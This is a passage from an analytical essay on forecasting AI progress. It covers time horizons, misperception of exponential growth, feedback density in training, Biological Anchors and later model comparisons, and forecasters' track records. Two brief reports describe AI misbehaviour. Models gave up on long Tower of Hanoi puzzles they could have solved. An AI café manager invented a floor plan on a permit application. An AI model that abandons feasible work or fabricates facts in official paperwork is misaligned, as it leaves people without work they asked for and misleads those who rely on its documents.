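Users face the same problem. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 4% a week, for instance from 5 hours to 5 hours and 12 minutes.

Many small gains certainly add up, but it is less clear that AI progress consists of them. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to two innovations. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, describes a field "dominated by lightning strikes", such as a silly bug that makes training a hundred times worse or a clever idea that makes models a hundred times more useful. A typical week would look unproductive on either account, because the gains are too small to notice or because no large one has happened yet. The smooth trend is consistent with both accounts, since adding up many companies'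 irregular advances also gives a fairly smooth line.

### Ideas get harder to find while effort grows

Researchers may also be right that their work keeps getting harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which doubled about every two years for decades. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

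Their accounting rests on a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold over about 43 years, halving roughly every ten years. The number of researchers doubled about as often, so chips kept improving at nearly the same rate, even though a chip engineer in 2014 would have been right to say that each advance was harder than the last.

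Something similar may be happening in AI, though the evidence is thinner. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin (2026) points out that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly thanks to shared code. Wiblin suggests that these much better tools have only kept progress roughly constant.

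An anecdote and a headcount cannot show how quickly AI ideas are getting harder to find, especially since compute grew over the same years. But if the mechanism is real, the trend stays steady only while inputs keep growing. Once a company could no longer add researchers or chips as quickly, the difficulty its staff already feel would begin to slow the trend too.

### Attention moves to what still fails

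When a model masters a task, people move on to harder ones. Suppose a researcher always gives an agent tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. The agent will fail half of them both this month and a year from now, even if the tasks are eight times longer by then. OpenAI's researchers did give agents longer tasks during 2026. Benchmark authors do much the same when they replace a saturated test with questions that current models get wrong.

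People may also become stricter about what counts as a failure. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants a series of blue and purple dots and had them pick out the blue ones. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. Participants also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. Warning participants about the effect, or paying them to resist it, did not remove it.

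If people judge AI in this way, an error that seemed minor among dozens of others will seem serious once it is the only one left. This is an argument by analogy. Levari and colleagues studied quick judgements of dots, faces and requests, whereas an engineer can look up how last year's model did on the same task.

### People extend exponential growth too slowly

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the original experiments on how people extrapolate exponential growth. They showed people an exponential series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Nine in ten gave less than half the correct value.

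Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, sum up the result in a formula. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the true exponent that they take into account, and α is a personal adjustment, usually close to 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1971 to 1975. With α set to 1, the formula predicts these answers for 1980:

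| Basis of the answer | Growth per year | Value in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct continuation | 2.72× | 22,026 |
| Typical intuition from numbers | 1.22× | 402 |
| Typical intuition from a graph | 1.04× | 181 |

Longer series did not improve extrapolation, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* indicates. Students did better when the numbers were falling. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students numbers that shrank exponentially, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students got the answers about right. In a second experiment, 27 students compared two curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. One started slowly and sped up, and the other started fast and slowed down. In two-thirds of their answers, the students expected the curve that started fast to get there first.

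People can misjudge exponential growth even when they are estimating the recent past, not predicting the future. In March 2020, participants in the study *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of coronavirus cases for each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

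How a growth rate is worded also affects people's estimates. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which some people learned that infections grew 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. When asked about future infections, people who saw the growth rate gave a median answer of 15,000, and those who saw the doubling time gave 256,000. The correct answer was close to a million in both cases. People did worst when asked how many infections a slower rate would prevent. That difficulty matters for AI because much of the disagreement is about whether the growth rate has changed.

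These findings are solid as psychology, but they probably explain the public's surprise better than specialists' errors. The students in the 1977 number experiment had 30 seconds per problem and were told not to use formal mathematics. AI forecasters work with logarithmic charts, on which exponential growth is a straight line and easy to extend. They also tend to quote doubling times, or the falling amount of compute needed for a fixed result, and both formats reduce the bias. Specialists who rely on a general impression are less protected from it. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth: Are People Aware of Their Errors?* strongly overestimated their own accuracy, and a calculator can correct the arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works. Guessing low is also sometimes sensible, because many real curves that start out exponential level off.

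### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

A forecaster can extend every existing trend correctly and still miss abilities that have no trend yet. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In 2013, an influential economics paper by Frey and Osborne argued that computers could take over only tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Deep learning proved this wrong. Economists then began to describe AI as a technology for cheap prediction, which fit the image classifiers of the time but not the text and code generators that followed. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, listing what AI could and could not do, mentions neither programming nor mathematics.

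Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. The estimate starts from the finding that 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. If 23% of those are worth automating, AI affects 4.6% of all tasks. Reducing the cost of these tasks by 15% makes them about 17.6% more productive, and 17.6% of 4.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of existing language models. But it omits tasks that AI will only be able to do later, which Erdil expects to bring most of the economic gains.

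For such tasks, Erdil proposes starting from what the human brain needs. The brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^24 FLOP in the billion seconds before a person turns 30. The largest training runs passed that level around 2023. Since developers also have enough data for most tasks, they still lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that doing so took less than the equivalent of 10^45 FLOP.

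Erdil assumes that AI research had used at most 10^30 FLOP by 2025 and would use 1,000 times more by 2030. Erdil also assumes that success is equally likely to come at each remaining order of magnitude up to 10^45. Research would then cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude by 2030, for a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks the true figure should be considerably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

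The number depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. If the search needs at most 10^40 FLOP, the chance before halving is 30%. If research had used only 10^26 FLOP by 2025, the low end of Erdil's range, the chance before halving is 16%. Erdil also grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent, which are the tasks benchmarks measure. The historical examples are all cases where AI exceeded expectations, so we can't tell from them how often a new ability arrives late.

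Erdil's prediction that AI would master scientific reasoning relatively early has held up well. Erdil reasoned that evolution has given people far better algorithms for seeing and moving than for doing science. Wiblin recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. The result does not favour Erdil's reasoning over its rivals, though, because mathematical proofs are also easy to check, and anyone who expected AI to improve fastest where feedback is good would have made the same prediction.

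### Why longer training tasks did not slow progress

Feedback is also central to one of the best arguments that progress should have slowed. In spring 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* why reinforcement learning on longer tasks had not held progress back.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the only feedback is whether an attempt passed or failed. This gives at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a minute or a day. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average. Longer attempts use more compute, so the feedback per FLOP falls as tasks get longer.

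The effect could be large. METR's 50% horizon for leading models rose from 1 hour to about 12 between February 2025 and February 2026. If training tasks grew longer by the same factor, and the compute per attempt grew in proportion, each FLOP would yield a twelfth as much feedback. Training with five times as much compute would then give 58% less feedback in total. Patel's question includes another reason to expect a slowdown. Developers had increased the compute for reinforcement learning by many orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1 and o3, and could not immediately do so again.

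But progress stayed fast and may even have sped up. More than 600 people entered the contest, but Patel awarded all three prizes to essays on the other questions.

Goedecke, in a post replying to Patel, suggests that companies may have learned to use their compute much better, largely by fixing mistakes. According to a story Goedecke repeats, OpenAI's first training run for GPT-4 added up many small values in a 16-bit number format, which ruins the result when the total gets large. Fixing one such bug could more than make up for a considerable loss of feedback.

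Goedecke also thinks progress may really have slowed without anyone noticing, because people easily spot the mistakes of a model less capable than they are but struggle to tell how far a more capable one exceeds them. People's impressions may well be limited in this way, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon do not rely on them, and both have risen faster since 2024.

A more promising suggestion is that long tasks require traits that developers can improve with little effort. Goedecke's example is *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 moves for ten disks. By Goedecke's account, the models failed because they refused to try once they worked out that they would need hundreds of moves, although they could easily have written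 a program to generate the moves. Goedecke's "pet theory" is that training on longer attempts taught models to keep going.

The argument for a slowdown also overlooks feedback that arrives before the end of a task. In programming, tests can check each part separately, so a long task can produce many signals. Wiblin calls this feedback density and reports that METR and others consider it perhaps the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. Companies have also invested heavily in suitable practice tasks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build them, for example to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

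A model can also get better at long tasks by training on short ones. If each step has an independent 1% chance of ruining the result, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If training on short tasks reduces that risk to 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks the model can do with the same chance of success.

Some of the progress came from outside reinforcement learning. Wiblin attributes Claude Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement mainly to its size, as it is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous models. The recent improvement in OpenAI's base models is further evidence that pre-training contributed.

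Companies don't publish how long their training tasks are, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributed. Feedback density has the best support, because AI has improved most where software can check partial results. If that is the main explanation, the argument behind Patel's question may still apply to work without such checks.

### Karpathy's reversal

Falling error rates per step may also explain why a steady trend can feel like a sudden change. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents, and he called existing agents "slop". In *Fortune*, Roytburg (2025) described Karpathy's assessment as sobering and said it had shaken the technology industry.

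On December 26, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape* (2026) reproduces his post, which compares AI agents to a powerful alien tool with no manual. According to The Decoder, he was soon programming mostly in English and believed that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, between the two statements, and Wiblin reports that it similarly impressed tens of thousands of programmers. But METR estimates that its time horizon was only about half a doubling longer than that of GPT-5, released in August.

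Wiblin's explanation is that the chance of a mistake at any one step fell low enough for delegation to become faster than doing the work by hand. A task of 100 steps, all of which must succeed, shows how abrupt this can be:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 25 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to spend the hour, so delegating saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than 42% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fall short of that threshold, while one at 99.5% would exceed it. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but with a threshold like this, a small improvement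 in reliability would lead programmers to start delegating such tasks.

Karpathy changed his mind less than the quotations suggest. Willison (2025) noted at the time that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent, something like an employee or intern a company would hire. A tool that writes code under a programmer's supervision can transform the job without meeting that definition. Wiblin also saw no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had emphasized in October, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job. Coding agents turned out to work without solutions to those problems, but an AI employee might still need them. Karpathy was also enthusiastic based on his own experience, and people often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work.

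### When the difficulty is real

Karpathy's caution in October drew on his work on self-driving cars at Tesla, and part of the interview is about why they took so long. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written in about 2023, uses the same case to argue that with some problems, people cannot see everything involved until they have solved the easier parts, so they keep finding more work to do.

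In 2007, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for driverless cars, and the promising results set off a multibillion-dollar race. By 2023, cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but many of their competitors had given up and the two companies were still expanding cautiously. Engineers had to learn about the obstacles in order, because a car had to stay in its lane before it could get far enough to meet windblown trash, and it had to stop braking for trash before it could cover enough miles to meet many fire crews. Nobody expected some of the problems, such as people disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, or a Cruise car driving into wet concrete.

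A simple model shows why rare situations can take so long. Suppose that the most common kind of unusual situation comes up once every mile, the second most common once every 4 miles, and the nth once every n² miles. A car that can handle the n most common kinds will meet one it can't handle about once every n miles:

| Kinds of situation the car can handle | Miles between failures | How often the rarest of them comes up |
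|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | every 100 miles |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | every million miles |
| 100,000 | about 100,000 | every 10 billion miles |

Making the car 100 times more reliable means handling 100 times as many kinds of situation, the rarest of which are 10,000 times harder to come across than the rarest it handled before. The car with 1,000 miles between failures would give an almost flawless demonstration, so outsiders who watched it would not know how much work remained, though its engineers would. Waymo has since begun selling driverless rides in several American cities, so the technology could work, but it took longer than the early demonstrations led people to expect.

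Second Thoughts applies the argument to AI in general. Researchers once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking to play chess, but chess programs did it by other means. GPT-4 likewise passed a biology exam with shallow reasoning and a vast store of knowledge. Critics who then said the test had not measured intelligence were moving the goalposts, but they had also learned something about the test. A less flattering explanation of why solved tasks stop counting is that some of them were never good evidence of the ability people cared about.

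Second Thoughts also noted that the tasks AI had mastered by 2023 needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace and took a qualified person a few minutes, without revision, so success at many of them was no reason to expect success at a different kind of work. It doubted that further scaling would take language models much beyond such tasks, but within three years agents were completing software projects that take a person a day or more and involve a great deal of revision.

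A self-driving car has to be right nearly every time, whereas tests catch many of a coding agent's mistakes and a failed attempt usually wastes only a little time and money. The comparison with cars therefore applies best to work that nobody checks and where mistakes are serious. The time horizon of Tesla's system grew so slowly that anyone who tracked reliability instead of demonstrations would have expected a long wait for self-driving. The slow growth of 80% time horizons at OpenAI is a similar reason for caution about how soon AI will do such work reliably.

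Wiblin describes several attempts to test AI on work like this. In one, the company Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm in 2026. It found an electricity supplier and ran the work of two baristas over Slack. But it also bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering supplies, which left the café without coffee or food for the day. It even invented the floor plan on an application for outdoor seating, which few human managers would do. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000, though many cafés run by people fail too.

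On Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in one year. Its creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000. Another tenfold gain would take AI past that mark, but it may not come if it depends on the long-term strategy that models still neglect. Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether AI is improving faster on messy work or on well-specified tasks.

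## What did early forecasts based on compute trends get wrong?

The best-known forecast based on these trends is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and projected when developers could afford that much. The median estimate was 2052. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), forecasters now mostly discuss dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

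### Six estimates of the compute required

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing had gone into producing it. That question has several defensible answers, so the report weighs six of them. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
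| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that waits up to 12 days for feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network that waits up to 32 years for feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

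The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much data as a person takes in per second. Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times the central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. (It is unrelated to METR's time horizon.)

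The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is enough to train a model on roughly 100 trillion examples if the effective horizon is nine hours, near the middle of the range. That amounts to 95 billion years of experience. Cotra called the effective horizon the biggest source of uncertainty. A model can learn to answer customers' calls from feedback on a few words at a time, and Cotra expected short-horizon models to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. But learning to master unfamiliar skills might require feedback that takes years to arrive, as it did in natural selection.

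For the other half of the calculation, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's output. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a ceiling that depended on the anchor. The full calculation gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

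### Cotra's revision and Davidson's model

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median forecast to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, mainly because Cotra now thought a less capable model would be enough. Cotra had earlier pictured a model able to do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022, automating most of the work in AI research seemed sufficient, because the resulting systems could then help develop the remaining capabilities. That work also seemed learnable from short-horizon training, which favoured the anchors that required less compute. Some evidence supported a later date. DeepMind's Chinchilla result implied that a brain-sized model would need more data than Cotra had assumed, and language models had fewer commercial uses than expected.

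Tom Davidson built this kind of feedback into an economic model in 2023. According to the abstract published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. In Davidson's simulation, AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, and investors spend more once they see how much AI can earn. The median time for the whole step was three years, compared with ten if effective compute grew at a steady 2.5× a year.

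According to Alexander, Davidson's median for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 without the feedback. Davidson still took the compute requirement from Cotra's method, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes, so any fault in the anchors carried over to his forecast.

### Crox's comparison with later data

John Crox's 2025 *Takeoff speeds update* compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. The table adds Cotra's assumptions. All figures are growth per year.

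| | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson | Data used by Crox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4× | 1.9× | about 2.5× |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3× | very slow growth | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Length of training runs | left out | left out | counted in spending |
| Training compute | 1.9× | about 1.9× | 4× to 5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3× | about 1.3× | about 3× |
| Effective compute | about 2.5× | about 2.5× | about 12× |

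The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was forecast at 30% a year but later estimated at about 200%. Whitfill and colleagues have since estimated 3.5× a year using a different method, so the higher figure does not depend only on Epoch AI's data, though the uncertainty discussed earlier still applies.

Alexander's version of the comparison has different totals, 3.6× a year for the old models and 10.7× for the later data. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and price but "got killed on algorithmic progress". On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77% of the shortfall using Alexander's totals and 53% using Crox's, where the rest comes from the old models underestimating growth in compute.

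Part of the disagreement is about which years to compare. Cotra expected compute to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and the 1.9× in the table describes the slower period. The template for the calculation starts from a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used about 5 × 10^26. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, so Cotra's starting point implied growth of 4.2× a year from 2020 to 2025, very close to the actual rate.

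### Where the 30% came from

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. An older survey of six fields, which a colleague had summarized for Cotra, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate than the image study had found, for two reasons quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

The first was that those studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Researchers can't directly reduce the cost of training a transformative model before one exists, so they have to make progress through substitutes such as better image classifiers. The second was that such a model might need advances in several partly separate areas, such as vision, language and movement.

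Cotra also wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said she had given this component the least thought. Readers who disagreed with her estimate could change it in the spreadsheet.

Alexander attributes the error to measuring progress by the compute needed to match AlexNet, an easy target for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Frontier models had much more room to improve. Cotra had few alternatives, since hardly anyone had tried to measure algorithmic progress by 2020. But a reader of the 2022 update pointed out that the same study by Hernandez and Brown had already found faster efficiency gains for some transformers and reinforcement-learning systems than for image classifiers. Another reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years when newer data suggested it doubled every year.

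Cotra's reasons for caution are still relevant. The 3× figure is for predicting text. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so we don't know whether the compute needed to train one has been falling at the same rate.

### What a wrong growth rate does to the date

If the requirement lies G orders of magnitude above today's models, while training compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the wait is

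years = G / (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Alexander's earlier *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives Cotra's median requirement as 10^35, so G, the gap in orders of magnitude, is 12. Cotra's source for the rate of progress, Hernandez and Brown, found 1.7×, but Cotra chose a lower rate. The table also includes the 1.7× rate to separate the effect of the source from the effect of that choice.

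| Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 17.9 |
| 3.6× | 1.7× | 15.3 |
| 3.6× | 3× | 11.6 |
| 1.9× | 1.3× | 30.6 |
| 1.9× | 3× | 15.9 |

With compute growing 3.6× a year, the low estimate of algorithmic progress delays the forecast date by 6.3 years, from 2032 to 2038 counting from 2020. About 2.6 years of the delay come from choosing a slower rate than the image study found, and 3.7 from the study's own estimate. The delay is proportional to the gap, so the same mistake would delay the date by only half as much if the gap were six orders of magnitude.

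The fourth row combines slow algorithmic progress with slow growth in compute and gives a date of 2051, which can explain a median in the 2050s where a delay of six years cannot. The close match is partly luck, since the formula ignores the rapid growth Cotra expected before 2025 and the ceilings that applied later. Starting from that row, correcting only the assumption about algorithms moves the date 14.7 years earlier, and correcting only the assumption about compute moves it 12.7 years earlier. The expected slowdown in compute therefore affected the date almost as much as the better-known error about algorithms.

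### Was it really one parameter?

The calculation above and the design of Cotra's model both suggest that correcting algorithmic progress alone would not have brought the forecast very close. Alexander concludes that it would have, and that misjudging one parameter can ruin an otherwise good forecast. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra allowed algorithms to improve by at most a factor of about 1,000 over their 2020 level. They would reach that ceiling around 2040 if they doubled every two years, or in 2026 if they improved 3× a year. Both dates are well before 2052, so raising the rate would hardly move a date that late unless the ceiling were raised too.

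Cotra may have been right that rising costs would slow the growth of training compute, but the slowdown could come some fifteen years earlier than Cotra expected, and at a much higher level of capability. In a 2022 reply to a reader, Cotra argued that growth would eventually slow because by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train. At the recent growth rate of 3.5× a year, spending on a single run would pass $17 billion in early 2028.

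Alexander also reports that Davidson's model, rerun with Epoch AI's numbers, predicts AGI (AI that can do any cognitive task) in 2030. Crox's post shows that the numbers on growth don't get that far by themselves:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None (the version Crox started from) | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
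| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 averages several scenarios, most of which assume that growth slows somewhat. The lower compute requirement is the more debatable change. Crox judged that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and from that derived a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, down from Davidson's original 10^36. Crox says the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and offers a range of 1% to 10%. The most aggressive scenario starts from 10% and has AI automating every task by the end of 2026. That scenario is already wrong, because OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

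Cotra's revision is further evidence that the early forecasts erred for more than one reason. She moved her median forecast a decade earlier, mostly because she changed what she counted as transformative and how she thought such a model might learn. Faster measured algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons.

### Objections to the anchors

Some critics think the growth rates are irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the amount of computing brains do is almost no guide to how much AI will need, because the two work so differently. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but that figure wouldn't help anyone predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky also points to the poor record of forecasts based on the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level AI around 2010, and by 1999 he had moved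 the date to 2040.

Alexander replies that the strange anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the answer. This defends the average well but doesn't answYudkowsky's complaint, since the remaining anchor is also a comparison with the brain. Errors in the anchors also matter less when effective compute grows faster. If the estimated compute requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date moves by 2.9 years when effective compute grows 10.8× a year, but by 7.6 years at the 2.5× Cotra assumed.

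Cotra's lifetime anchor has been roughly tested. If algorithms have improved 3× a year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the anchor's median. Transformative AI did not follow, which is consistent with the 5% weight Cotra gave this anchor. At the later growth rates, effective compute would reach the median of the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030.

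Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach long before brute force succeeded in the 2050s. Alexander sees no such break so far, because scaling laws have mostly held and reasoning models were a smaller change than Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that the dates were too late but wrong about the reason. Cotra had anticipated part of Yudkowsky's objection, writing that her model probably understates the chance of transformative AI at later dates because the field will by then have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Epoch AI accordingly describes the brute-force calculation as a "soft upper bound" on the date.

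Forecasters also disagree about how freely the model's inputs can be chosen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, recalls adjusting the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to fit his own views and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objects that a method that can produce 2030 as easily as 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo answers that working through the model changed his intuitions. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that such a model can be useful in private, but that publishing an estimate that needs so many caveats is a mistake. The commenter had once persuaded an employer to leave out a ten-year forecast of the market for carbon fibre in cars because no available method could produce a useful number.

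### Scoring a date that has not arrived

As of December 2026, no AI has had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so Cotra's median forecast of 2052, which came from a wide range, could still prove right. Cotra gave a 10% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2031, and someone would still have to build the model. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, Cotra will have given low odds to what happened, but that sometimes happens with any forecast.

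Cotra's range was still probably too narrow. Alexander recounts that Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made this criticism in 2022. Cotra spread probability over the anchors but used single fixed rates of change for the price of computing and for algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had allowed algorithmic efficiency to grow by anywhere from 1.3× to 3× a year, that uncertainty alone would have spread the date for a given anchor over more than six years if compute grew 3.6× a year, and over almost fifteen if it grew 1.9× a year.

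## How accurate have surveyed experts and skilled forecasters been?

Cotra's median date is still 25 years away, but other forecasters have answered questions that resolve within a year or two, so their record is easier to judge. They have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks. On other questions about AI, they have erred in both directions.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The other two tested how well AI recognizes what happens in videos and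 how well image classifiers label pictures altered to fool them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They had not expected MATH to pass 50% until 2025.

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH partly because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve. The logistic scale corrects for this. On that scale, forecasters expected MATH to improve by 0.67 units from its starting score of 6.9%, and it improved by 2.61. They expected MMLU to improve by 0.53 units from 44%, and it improved by 0.97. Even with the correction, progress was nearly four times as fast as forecast on MATH and nearly twice as fast on MMLU.

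The size of the error also depended on timing, because Google published the 50.3% score on the day the question resolved. The score came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even then, Minerva's score would have been more than double the 21% forecast for 2023.

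Hypermind's forecasters may also not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Steinhardt therefore also paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group that had a strong record and faced no such limits. Samotsvety put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years later. Steinhardt had found Hypermind's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high.

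The ranking of forecasters changed a year later, when Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored forecasts for June 2023, including his own from July 2022. Accuracy on MATH had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and accuracy on MMLU was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly noted that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

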